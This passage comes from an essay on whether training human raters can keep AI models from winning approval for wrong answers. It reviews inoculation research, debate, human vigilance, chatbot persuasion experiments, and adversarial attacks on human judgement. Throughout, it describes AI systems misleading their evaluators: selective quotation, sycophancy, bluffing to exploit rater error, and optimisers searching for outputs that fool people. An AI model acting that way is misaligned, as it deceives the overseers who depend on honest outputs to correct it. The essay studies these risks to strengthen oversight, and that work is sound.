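The videos improved recognition more than they improved judgements of trustworthiness or decisions about sharing. One likely reason is that the recognition question told people what to look for. Viewers who had just watched a video about false dichotomies had to say whether a post contained one. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *The Table of Media Bias Elements*, caution that recognising a technique does not guarantee resisting it, though the two tend to go together. Judging trustworthiness is closest to an evaluator's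 job, and the effects there are modest, though respectable for 90 seconds of teaching. Roozenbeek and colleagues compare their recognition results with an improvement of 0.20 in detecting false headlines after people read a short list of digital literacy tips.

The size of the effect did not consistently depend on viewers' politics, education, analytical thinking or existing susceptibility to misinformation. Teaching may therefore help susceptible people, such as those the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study learned to target, about as much as it helps everyone else, though they would still be more susceptible than others.

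Two of the videos also ran as adverts on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched for at least 30 seconds, at roughly five cents per view. Within a day, some of them saw a single headline and chose which technique, if any, it used from four options. Roozenbeek and colleagues collected 11,432 answers from viewers and 11,200 from similar users who had not seen a video. The viewers recognised the technique about 5% more often on average, just short of the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would be of interest. Still, a skippable advert had some effect after a typical gap of 18 hours, which is notable. But every headline contained a technique, so the test could not show whether viewers had also begun to see techniques that weren't there.

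Other experiments tested what people do when nobody tells them to look for manipulation. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed real misinformation to 2,430 people in the UK on a simulated social media platform. Inoculation reduced engagement with the misinformation more than tags marking posts as false did. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, reported less encouraging results. A paid rater's situation lies between a quiz and a feed, since she knows she is there to judge but not which technique to expect. A user who gives a thumbs-up in passing is closer to someone scrolling through a feed, so the same lesson may help users less than it helps raters.

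### Teaching people how to check and how to reason

While inoculation teaches people about messages, lateral reading teaches them to leave the message and see what others say about its source. A web page's author controls the signs of quality a reader might look for on the page, including the design, the tone and the list of credentials, but has much less control over what other people have written elsewhere.

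The same reasoning applies to a chatbot's answer. In the example of the investment fund, looking up the full record elsewhere would have revealed the losses the chatbot left out, even to a user who did not know what was missing. But lateral reading takes time and requires an independent source, so it is less useful to a rater judging a newly written program or an answer about a private document.

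Debiasing games focus on the player's own reasoning errors. A player makes a decision, learns which bias affected it, and tries again with a new problem. The games often target confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already thinks. If a programmer in the study by Wen and colleagues had learned to look for evidence against her first impression, she might have gone beyond a few simple tests and tried inputs likely to break the program.

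Research on forecasting offers some evidence that the benefits of general training in reasoning can last. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) cites the Good Judgment Project, a large study of people who predict world events. Brief training in probability improved its participants' forecasts, and the benefit was still there one to two years later. The best amateurs, known as superforecasters, outperformed many professionals and improved further with practice. Unlike world events, however, a model's outputs can adapt to the mistakes of the people judging them if the model is trained on their ratings.

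### A proposal to train judges

Irving and Askell, then at OpenAI, hoped to find or train "superjudges" of AI systems, as the Good Judgment Project had done with forecasters. They concentrated on debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. Because the systems learn whatever wins, debate produces honest answers only if honesty is the best way to convince the judge.

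Irving and Askell suspected that debate would work only with judges above some level of ability. Capable judges would use the arguments to overcome their own biases, while weaker judges would reward debaters for exploiting those biases. If so, a modest improvement from training could matter a great deal, provided it moved judges past the threshold. Irving and Askell described the threshold as an intuition and allowed that even strong judges might fall short on many questions.

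Their programme would begin by measuring how well untrained people judge debates. Researchers would then look for ways to identify good judges, check whether the ability carries over from one subject to another, and compare training methods such as practice, peer review, debiasing, and argument mapping (diagramming how claims support one another). Developers choose their judges, so they could also drop people who did badly after training, which a public education campaign cannot do.

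Language models in 2019 could not yet hold such debates, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as debaters. The experimenters would know the right answer, but the judge would not. The debaters would need practice, especially at lying, because a judge who catches clumsy liars may still fail against skilled ones. In the inoculation trials, by contrast, researchers wrote or selected misleading posts but did not refine them to fool people who had taken the lesson.

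*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* reports a few informal debates but no test of training. In one debate about theoretical computer science, a layperson chose the lying expert because they had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert did not notice. Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout the next debate, and everyone who judged it identified the honest expert. They did not treat these debates as real data. But asking questions might have cleared up the first judge's misunderstanding, so some apparent failures of judgement may call for a better procedure rather than a better-trained judge.

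### Inoculation for AI users

Komissarov applies inoculation to people who use AI systems. Unlike in traditional inoculation, he notes, the misleading source is a system shaped by user approval, which need not intend to manipulate anyone, and the aim is to develop a new skill rather than protect an existing belief. Learners practise deciding whether to accept an AI output, verify it, or pass the matter to a human expert.

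Komissarov expects students to begin with enthusiasm, become disillusioned when an AI fails them, and finally learn when to trust it. He thinks instruction alone cannot replace the disillusionment, because a student whom an AI has fooled becomes more resistant than one who has only heard that this can happen.

His main example is an online programming course with 57 students in autumn 2025, in which an AI voice assistant helped to teach. One student asked an AI for feedback on a statistical method. The AI praised the method but missed a basic design error that another student spotted immediately. The first student then made a habit of asking the AI what was wrong with an approach before asking for its approval.

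The story is consistent with the theory but does not test it. The course had no control group and no validated measure of trust, and Komissarov was watching his own students with the theory in mind. He acknowledges all this and calls the work theory-building.

Some of the evidence he cites is also weaker than he suggests. He writes that *Bad News* showed that active participation works better than passive exposure, but the 2019 study had no control group, and Basol and colleagues left the comparison with passive methods to future research. He also argues that a more upsetting failure should produce more resistance because it feels more threatening. Yet the meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which he cites for other points, found no significant increase in resistance with greater threat.

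Komissarov writes that a proper trial would randomly assign people to inoculation, ordinary teaching about AI's failings, or no teaching. It would use validated measures of trust, observe people's real decisions after a delay, and include kinds of distortion that the lesson had not covered. The delay matters because the effects of inoculation fade. Researchers are already testing refreshers, such as the five-minute version of *Bad News* in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*.

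### What a lesson for raters could look like

Suppose a company employs raters to judge an AI's answers to questions about documents, much like the reading task Wen and colleagues used. A trainer wants to teach the raters about selective quotation, which means quoting a source's real words but leaving out others that change their meaning. Menzner and Leidner catalogue 38 kinds of biased language and suggest that such a list could be a basis for lessons like this.

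The trainer first warns the raters that some answers will be wrong even though every quotation in them is genuine. She then shows them a council's review of a new bus lane and the question "Did the lane make buses faster?" The AI has answered yes, because the review says "journey times fell by four minutes". The full sentence is "Journey times fell by four minutes in the first week, then returned to their old level and stayed there." The example is weak enough to see through because the missing words come straight after the quotation.

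Next, the trainer names the technique and explains why it works. A rater who finds the quotation may feel that she has checked the answer, when she has only confirmed that the quotation exists. The trainer therefore teaches her to find the quotation, read what comes before and after it, and ask whether the answer still follows.

The raters then judge new cases without being told which are misleading. One case is about whether an art conservator's letter recommends cleaning a painting. The AI says it does and quotes her remark that "cleaning would bring back the original colours". Two paragraphs later, she warns that the paint is too thin to survive cleaning and advises the owner to leave the painting alone. This case is harder than the first because the sentence after the quotation doesn't show that the quotation is misleading.

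In another case, the question is whether a ferry could sail on Tuesday. The AI says no and quotes a harbour notice: "No vessel may leave before Thursday." The rest of the notice only tells crews where to moor, so the raters should approve the answer. Without cases like this, they might learn to distrust all quotations. After each case, the trainer gives the correct verdict and explains it. At the end, she compares the raters' hit rate and false approval rate with those of colleagues who have not taken the lesson. In an active version, the raters would also write a misleading answer using only genuine quotations.

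In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the lesson should help most with invented quotations, since a rater who searched for one would not find it. Selective quotations would be harder to catch. With only three minutes for a long passage, a rater might know what to look for and still run out of time before reaching the sentence that mattered.

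## The case that people already resist most persuasion

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at the French research organisation CNRS, thinks people are not easy to mislead even without preparation, which would weaken the case for inoculation. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), he argues that people are careful about what they believe, and that nearly all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by religious leaders, politicians or advertisers. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him for its podcast, summarises his view by saying that people are much too hard to influence rather than too easy.

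The argument builds on the idea of epistemic vigilance, a set of mental checks that protect people from being misinformed. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010), which Mercier co-wrote, explains why humans would have such checks. A listener wants true information, but a speaker wants to produce some effect on the listener, and a lie sometimes does that better than the truth. If listening usually did people more harm than good, they would stop. People constantly rely on what others tell them, so they must judge whom to trust well enough to benefit from communication on average.

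Sperber and colleagues compare this vigilance to walking through a crowd. We trust strangers not to bump into us, but we also watch where they are going, mostly without noticing, and become more alert when someone looks distracted or aggressive. People can be vigilant in this sense and still trust others, though not blindly.

*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews evidence that people check what they are told in three ways. Suppose a heating engineer tells a homeowner that her boiler is about to fail. She can compare this with what she already knows (the boiler is only three years old), consider the source (he understands boilers, but he also sells them) and weigh his reasons (he shows her a crack). According to *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, people reject messages that clash with their beliefs unless they trust the source or hear good arguments, in which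 case they sensibly change their minds. Mercier calls this open vigilance. He accepts that many false beliefs are popular, but thinks most of them have little effect on behaviour.

All three checks are harder to apply to an AI's answer. An evaluator often knows little about the subject, so almost any answer may seem plausible. She may also misjudge the source, like the user who thought the chatbot's advice about the fund was neutral. Sperber and colleagues add that people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's behaviour, even after training and even when the speaker is a three-year-old. The evaluator is left to judge the reasons given, and training on human approval tends to make those sound more convincing.

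### Whether people believe first and check later

Some psychologists think that people believe information automatically and that rejecting it takes effort. *Belief* defends this theory, which is named after the philosopher Spinoza. Sperber and colleagues describe an experiment often used to support it. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each one was true or false. When the researchers distracted people just as "false" appeared, people tended to remember the statement as true.

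Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", they found no automatic acceptance. However, *Belief* cites further evidence that people draw conclusions from things they accepted while distracted, which suggests they had done more than guess on a memory test.

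Both sides agree that rejecting false information can take effort, and Sperber and colleagues expect people to make very little when the information doesn't concern them. This is a problem for paid evaluation. A rater judging her ninetieth answer of the day, about tax rules in a country she will never visit, is more like the people learning Hopi words than someone deciding whether Patrick is a good father. Paying her for accuracy gives her a reason to care, but it doesn't make the subject more familiar.

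### Influence outside the laboratory

Simon accepts that chatbots can persuade people in experiments, but calls this the "easy" part. He compares the average shift of roughly 10 points out of 100 in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine. The participants were also paid to listen, whereas a campaign has to win people's attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost a political campaign $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. The conversations cost very little, so most of that money would presumably be spent on reaching people.

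This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will soon control elections, but a much weaker reason to think evaluators will resist persuasion. A rater's job is to read the answers, and a user has usually started the conversation, so the model already has their attention. The persuasion also doesn't have to last, because a mistaken approval can enter the training data as soon as the rater submits it, even if she later changes her mind.

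Evaluators may also have little at stake in a single judgement. Mercier argues that people who let an advert sway them between two nearly identical brands of toothpaste are not gullible, because they lose almost nothing by switching. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of his book agrees, but argues that responding to such minor cues still creates opportunities for manipulation. A user choosing between two similar chatbot answers similarly has little to lose, but a developer may train a model on thousands of such choices.

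### How more suspicion could do harm

In the first section's example, Training B only made an evaluator more suspicious, and she gave seven fewer correct verdicts out of 100. The drop could be larger for someone who is already cautious. Suppose another evaluator starts by approving only 42 of 70 right answers and three of 30 wrong ones, which gives her 69 correct verdicts. After a similar course, she approves 28 right answers and one wrong one. She catches two more errors but rejects 14 more good answers, so her correct verdicts fall to 57. Because she had few errors left to catch, she rejects more good answers for each extra error she catches than a less cautious evaluator would.

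People who trust others more may even be better at judging whom to trust. In a review of Mercier's book, Harkness (2020) describes experiments by the social scientist Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at working out who was trustworthy. She suggests that we learn to judge trustworthiness by trusting people and sometimes finding out that we were wrong. Someone who never trusts anyone doesn't get this feedback. But good judges of character may be more trusting because trusting is less risky for them, so the finding doesn't prove that suspicion makes people worse judges.

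People seem to be more cautious when they dislike what they hear. Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* reports a University of Michigan study of 482 US adults, who chose what to do in a personal dilemma, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. A chatbot then agreed or disagreed with their reasoning. Agreement made people more confident in their choice, but disagreement did not make them significantly less confident. People who met with disagreement tended to see the chatbot as machine-like and were less interested in using AI for similar conversations.

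The dilemmas had no right answers, so the participants may have been sensible to stand firm. But the result suggests that people who check answers against their own beliefs resist only those that conflict with their views, and easily accept those that confirm them. They need to be more careful with answers they agree with, and a general warning about AI could instead make them quicker to dismiss answers they disagree with.

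Not all evaluators start out cautious. Readers in Wen and colleagues' study had a false approval rate above 40% even before RLHF. A company therefore can't use Mercier's general claim about human nature to determine whether its own raters are too trusting or too suspicious.

### When chatbots change people's minds

Open vigilance predicts that people will change their minds when they hear good reasons, and some of the evidence on chatbots fits this. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports experiments in which chatbots moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, and opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to 10 points. The chatbots mostly relied on politeness and evidence, and those told not to use facts were far less persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, says this contradicts the common view that people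 ignore facts that conflict with their political loyalties.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford emphasises the same mixture of civility and evidence, and considers such persuasion good. But the evidence was not always true. If people are vigilant about reasons, false evidence should persuade them less than true evidence, so a test of Mercier's view has to measure the accuracy of the evidence as well as changes in opinion.

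Comparisons between AI and human persuaders also leave the question open. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 results from seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no significant difference between the two. The estimated difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09).

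The analysis compared AI with human persuaders, not with no persuasion, so the tie doesn't show that AI fails to persuade people, as both could have been very persuasive. The results varied a lot from study to study. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, the topic and the format together, AI did better relative to humans in back-and-forth conversations than in single messages. But they acknowledge that 12 results are too few to separate these influences, and their paper counts five conversational results in one place and four in another. They stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7, all now several generations old.

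### Newer models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tests newer models against much stronger human opponents. Kobi Hackenburg, who also led the 2025 study of political persuasion, ran four experiments with his co-authors between October 2025 and May 2026. They preregistered all four, publishing their plans before collecting the data. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

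The first three experiments measured changes of opinion in much the same way as the 2025 study, but the persuader was either an AI or a person, and the researchers did not tell participants which. Participants discussed a UK policy with the persuader by text, typically for 14 minutes, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
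|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI beat the debaters by 4.6 points despite their skill and preparation. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. Among people who had opposed the policy at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of persuaders. None of the human persuaders had an estimated effect larger than AI's average.

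Knowledge of the issue seems to have helped participants resist AI a little. AI moved participants further than humans did, by 7.0 points among those who knew less about the issue beforehand and still by 5.4 points among those who knew more. This is weak support for education, because the researchers didn't teach anyone about the issues, and people who already follow politics may differ from others in many ways.

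In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant, and AI was still 4.1 points more persuasive.

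The paper's conclusion that "Training humans does not appear to close that gap" refers to training the persuaders. The participants whose opinions were at stake received no training, so the study doesn't test whether training can help people resist AI persuasion.

The researchers then limited the AI's messages to about the same length as the debaters' (around 50 words instead of nearly 300) and made it wait about a minute and a half before replying. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This suggests that such limits are a possible defence. It also helps explain why AI was so persuasive, because the limits cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to about 12.

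Mercier's view doesn't easily explain how participants responded to those claims. They were barely more likely to sense that their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated as accurate ones with changes in opinion, and just as strongly with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Participants apparently responded to evidence, as open vigilance predicts, but couldn't tell which evidence was sound. However, they were strangers in a paid study, and giving an opinion on a policy gave them little reason to check each claim.

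Other results from the study fit Simon's argument better. In September 2026, the researchers again contacted participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The fourth experiment measured behaviour by asking people to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered the same choice about four and a half months later.

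### Arguing back

People can also resist persuasion by arguing back. Someone who answers an argument has to think of reasons for her own view, which strengthens that view. Inoculation relies partly on this effect when it gives people refutations.

But people seem to argue less when they think they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Tomaino and his co-author Jung told some participants that their partner was an AI and others that it was a person. A language model wrote the replies in both cases and always argued against the participant's view, so the two groups differed only in what they believed about their partner. Those who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less, used fewer words such as "but" and "however",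 and changed their minds more.

Participants apparently saw no point in arguing with a partner that wouldn't change its mind. Many thought that an AI couldn't hold a real opinion, or that its position was fixed in advance. When the researchers said that the AI could be persuaded, or asked participants to try to persuade it, participants argued more and the AI's advantage shrank. Tomaino's account doesn't give the size of these effects, and people may behave differently on questions they care about more than exercise times.

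The finding weakens a defence based on counter-arguing, because people might learn refutations and never bother to use them. Training could therefore give people a reason to argue, and the experiments suggest that a short instruction might be enough. However, the label cannot explain why AI beat the debaters, because participants in that study did not know which partners were AI.

Tomaino reports that AI lost its advantage over a supposed human author when the researchers replaced the conversation with a single message that participants couldn't answer. The tendency to argue less with AI is therefore more likely to affect people who chat with a system than raters who mark finished answers. Those who chat include users, testers and overseers who question a model about its work.

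But arguing strengthens a wrong opinion as easily as a right one. An evaluator who mistakenly thinks an answer is wrong, and has learned to defend her first impression, will find it harder to accept a good explanation. Arguing with the model is also an unreliable way to check its answers. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who tried to check a language model's advice on a business case. When they challenged its suggestions, the model defended its original answer more forcefully the harder they pushed. MIT Sloan recommends teaching employees to recognise AI's persuasion tactics and to check its answers outside the chat. A useful lesson would therefore teach an evaluator to look for objections to her own view as well as to the answer.

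### Changing an opinion and approving a wrong answer

One can accept all these results and still deny that we can learn much about evaluators from them. Approving a wrong answer is a mistake, but changing a political opinion isn't necessarily one. An evaluator also usually has a narrower task. She knows that the answer may be wrong, may earn more for a correct verdict, and can sometimes test the answer herself. For example, a programmer who runs a program and sees it crash can reject it without weighing its author's arguments.

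This is a fair objection to using the debate results to estimate how often evaluators approve wrong answers. But evaluators can sometimes be easier to persuade than the people in the debate experiments. A voter has years of opinions and experience to weigh against a chatbot's case for a new policy, while an evaluator may be reading about a subject for the first time. The people in the experiments could also shift their views a little without changing sides, but an evaluator who has to choose between two answers may need only a small push to pick the wrong one.

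People can also be misled when they have good reason to get the answer right. The evaluators in the study by Wen and colleagues had money at stake and were still misled more often by models trained with RLHF. One study included by Hölbling and colleagues used a quiz, which is closer to an evaluator's task than a political discussion is. The quiz-takers became less accurate and earned less money when AI persuaders argued for wrong answers, and became more accurate and earned more when the persuaders argued for right ones. Many of them apparently couldn't tell good advice from bad.

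## The case that training cannot keep up with an optimiser

A trainer could teach the quiz-takers who followed bad advice to recognise that kind of advice. Some researchers think this would help only for a while, because an AI selected for winning people over would end up giving bad advice of a kind they had not learned to recognise. Their argument has four premises:

1. Every evaluator, trained or not, would approve some wrong outputs.
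2. An optimiser can search for those outputs.
3. People learn slowly and one at a time. A software company can send a fix to every copy of a program, but nobody can do this for a workforce of raters.
4. A lesson covers only the tricks its authors know about.

If all four are true, each lesson protects people against some methods of persuasion, and the optimiser switches to another. The argument doesn't require people to be gullible. Even if Mercier is right that people reject most misleading messages, an optimiser would still succeed if it found the few they accept.

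The first premise comes from machine learning. An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a judge, human or machine, give a wrong answer. Small changes to a photo, for instance, can make an image-recognition program label a school bus as an ostrich. Very capable systems have similar weaknesses. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the AI safety research organisation FAR AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo itself, and the opponent won 97% of the time.

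Engineers often respond with adversarial training, which shows a system examples of attacks together with the right answers. A lesson for raters works in much the same way. FAR AI's essay cites research in which language models remained exploitable after a lot of this training. Defences can also make a system worse at its ordinary work. DensePure, a leading defence for image recognition in 2022, correctly labelled 84% of unaltered photos, compared with 91% for the best undefended program. Training B in the first section had a similar drawback, because the evaluator caught more wrong answers but rejected more right ones.

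### Wei Dai and Beth Barnes

In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked why people should be any different from machines in this respect. His main concern was that an AI might corrupt people's values, meaning what they want and what they consider right, while trying to help them. He argued that if an AI keeps looking for whatever its users like most, it is in effect searching for inputs on which their judgement fails. If asked for moral arguments, it might produce some that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai came to suspect that people judge sensibly only in a small range of familiar situations and badly almost everywhere else, though he had once thought of human errors as like software bugs, which show up in rare cases.

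Dai also thought that attackers have an advantage over defenders. It is easy to measure whether someone has accepted an idea, so it is fairly easy to train an AI to make people accept ideas. A defender has to tell manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a simple measure of that. People could refuse all outside contact, but then they would stop learning from others.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* quotes Dai's description of a future system that can produce the most convincing arguments for any conclusion and any audience. It suggests that most people may already live in such a world, and that those without trusted filters may dismiss clever arguments for that reason. This might protect a voter, but an evaluator who dismissed every clever argument would reject many good answers.

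Dai's argument applies less well to questions that people can settle by checking than to questions about values, which they can't settle that way. A programmer who sees a program crash, for example, does not have to judge whether its author sounded convincing.

Beth Barnes, who later founded the AI testing organisation METR, argues in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that developers might find it easy to train a persuader, because conversations are short and people can report their opinions straight afterwards. She calculates that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats at $20 an hour. Training a system to explain things correctly is harder, because somebody has to know which explanations are correct. She therefore expects simple customer feedback to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear, even at companies that never set out to build a persuader. OpenAI's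 sycophantic update to GPT-4o later fitted this description quite well.

Barnes also gives reasons for doubt. Evolution should have left strangers with few easy ways to manipulate us, political canvassing seemed to have very small effects, and opinions reported just after a conversation are a poor guide to what people will believe or do later. The experiments against expert persuaders have since weakened the point about small effects, at least for opinions measured straight after a conversation. The last point matters less for evaluators than for voters, because an evaluator's mistaken approval counts even if she later changes her mind.

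Barnes estimated a 15% chance that what she called highly competent persuasion would become possible at least a year before AI could plan strategically over long periods. By her demanding standard, a person who knew the AI might be lying, and could talk to it for as long as they liked, would have an even chance of coming away trusting it more than other sources for the next few days. She described her numbers as very made-up. Her list of possible defences includes teaching people critical thinking, alongside filters and limits on building persuasive systems.

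### Adversarial examples for people

Researchers have tested the first premise most directly with images. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) examined whether pictures altered to fool machines would also fool people. They could not run a search on a human brain, so they altered each photo until it fooled ten neural networks, each with an added layer that blurs an image roughly as the eye does. A change that fools ten different networks is more likely to fool another one, and they hoped the same would hold for people.

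The 38 participants saw each photo for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and then pressed a button to say what the photo showed, for example a cat or a dog. In some trials neither answer was right. For instance, the researchers might have altered a photo of an aeroplane so that the networks would call it a dog. Participants chose the intended animal more often than chance, so the alteration had influenced which wrong answer they gave. In other trials one answer was right, and participants made more errors on altered photos than on the originals.

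To check whether the alteration had simply made the photos harder to see, Elsayed and colleagues also applied the added pattern upside down, which kept the amount of visual noise the same but broke its connection to the picture. People made fewer mistakes with the flipped pattern, most clearly on photos of pets and vegetables.

The altered photos generally did not fool people who could look for as long as they liked. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that the brain may use the extra time to correct its first impression, but they also say that people with more time may have different weaknesses, which a search on these networks would not find. Later research on human vision suggests that longer viewing doesn't always protect people. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the experimenters, connected the finding to a larger worry about AI generating video, audio and text aimed at one particular person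 in his 2023 talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*.

Reading an argument is very different from glimpsing, for a fifteenth of a second, a cat that looks slightly like a dog. A reader takes in an argument over minutes, can go back to an earlier sentence and may already know something that contradicts it. The image experiments show that people share some blind spots with machines and that a search can find them without testing anyone, but not that a careful reader has similar blind spots for arguments. A hurried rater, though, has less chance to correct a first impression.

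Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, studied decisions that people make over many rounds of a simple game. They trained a neural network on records of people playing normally, until it could predict their next choice. They then trained a second network, the adversary, to steer the first, which stood in for people as a reward model does in RLHF. Finally, they used the adversary on new players.

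In one game, players chose repeatedly between two squares and saw a smiley face whenever their choice earned a reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, so neither was better overall, but it controlled when to place them. Its goal was to get players to choose one particular square. It rewarded that square early and, once players had settled on it, used up the other square's rewards while nobody was choosing it. The 157 players chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

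The second game asked players to press a key for one shape and not to press it for another, rarer one. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how each person was playing. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In the third game, players invested money with a partner who could return some of it. An adversary trained to earn as much as possible began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply once players trusted it. The same method can also serve a benign aim, since another adversary, trained to make the two players' earnings as equal as possible, narrowed the gap between them.

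The game with the squares resembles the advice about the investment fund. Every smiley face was accurate, and players went wrong because the adversary controlled which accurate information they saw. But nobody had warned or taught the players, and they had no way to look behind the other square. A player who knew that each square held 25 rewards could have worked out that the unpopular square's remaining rewards were either still to come or already wasted. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the second premise, that an optimiser can find and use human weaknesses, than for the claim that training can't remove them.

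Researchers have since used a similar method on the explanations that AI systems give for their recommendations. They modelled how people combine a recommendation with its explanation, then used the model to alter explanations and move people's decisions towards chosen targets. People often noticed nothing odd. Weighing AI recommendations is closer to an evaluator's work than choosing between squares, but the result still doesn't show how people would do after training.

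### How search multiplies a small weakness

Suppose a trained evaluator would approve 5% of the wrong answers an AI might give her. Call this rate p. An optimiser can write N different versions of a wrong answer and needs only one that she would approve. It fails only if she would reject them all, so

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^N

With 100 versions, the chance that the evaluator rejects every one is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the optimiser succeeds 99.4% of the time. If further training halves p to 2.5%, the optimiser still succeeds 92% of the time. To hold its success rate to 5%, the evaluator would have to approve only about 0.05% of wrong answers, a hundredth of the original 5%.

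| Wrong answers the evaluator would approve (p) | 1 version | 10 versions | 100 versions | 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99.4% | almost 100% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | 22% | 92% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

In the table, training that halves p nearly halves the optimiser's success when the optimiser has ten versions to choose from, but makes little difference when it has a thousand.

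The calculation assumes that the versions are independent, so that rejecting one doesn't change her chance of rejecting the next. Often they aren't. If she knows that the capital of Australia is Canberra, no rewording will persuade her that it is Sydney. Suppose she knows the subject of 19 questions out of 20 and rejects every wrong answer to them, but would accept any answer to the last one. She still accepts 5% of wrong answers on average, but a hundred versions succeed no more often than one. A real evaluator will be somewhere between this case and full independence. If the 100 versions are ten independent ideas, each phrased in ten similar ways, the optimiser's chance of success is close to 40%.

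It also assumes that the optimiser can tell which version will work without showing her the others. A predictor might flag 80% of the versions that would fool her, but also 20% of those that wouldn't. Among 100 versions, it would flag about four of the five that work and 19 of the 95 that don't. An optimiser that chose one of these 23 at random would succeed about 17% of the time, which is more than three times the original 5% but far below 99.4%. Halving p would then reduce the optimiser's success to about 9%, so training would keep most of its value.

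Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment on political persuasion suggests that real searches fall well short of the ideal one in the table. Picking the most promising of a dozen or more replies at every turn added only a few points to the models' effect on opinion, though changing someone's opinion is not the same as getting them to approve something by mistake. But model training repeats the selection over many rounds, each starting from whatever worked before, so even a weak predictor of which replies will work can do a lot of damage.

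Without a predictor, an optimiser has to try its versions on the evaluator herself, and she may catch it. If the developer steps in after three caught attempts, the optimiser succeeds about 14% of the time when p is 5% and about 7% of the time when p is 2.5%.

Penalties can change what a model learns to attempt. Suppose a model cannot answer a question correctly. Responding "I don't know" scores zero, a bluff that fools the evaluator earns one point, and a failed bluff loses a tenth of a point. If evaluators fall for 20% of bluffs, bluffing earns 0.12 points on average, so training will encourage it. If they fall for only 5%, bluffing loses 0.045 points on average, so training will discourage it. Teaching evaluators to catch more bluffs could therefore make honesty score better than bluffing, even if they still miss some, unless the model can predict which bluffs will work and bluff only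 then.

Differences between people also help the defence, because an attacker can't always fool all evaluators at once. The third premise includes only the defender's disadvantage, that nobody can fix them all at once. In simulations, Dezfouli and colleagues tested the adversary they had built for humans against a standard learning algorithm, and the one they had built for the algorithm against their model of human players. Each got its target choice only 55% to 58% of the time, far less than against the kind of learner it had trained on. If three evaluators each approve 5% of wrong answers independently, all three would approve a given wrong answer about once in 8,000 times, and a search through 100 versions would find one that fools them all about 1% of the time. But people who share a weakness are not independent. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, most evaluators made more mistakes after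 the model was trained with RLHF, so a second opinion from a similar person may help much less than it would if their errors were independent.

### Correcting exploits as they appear

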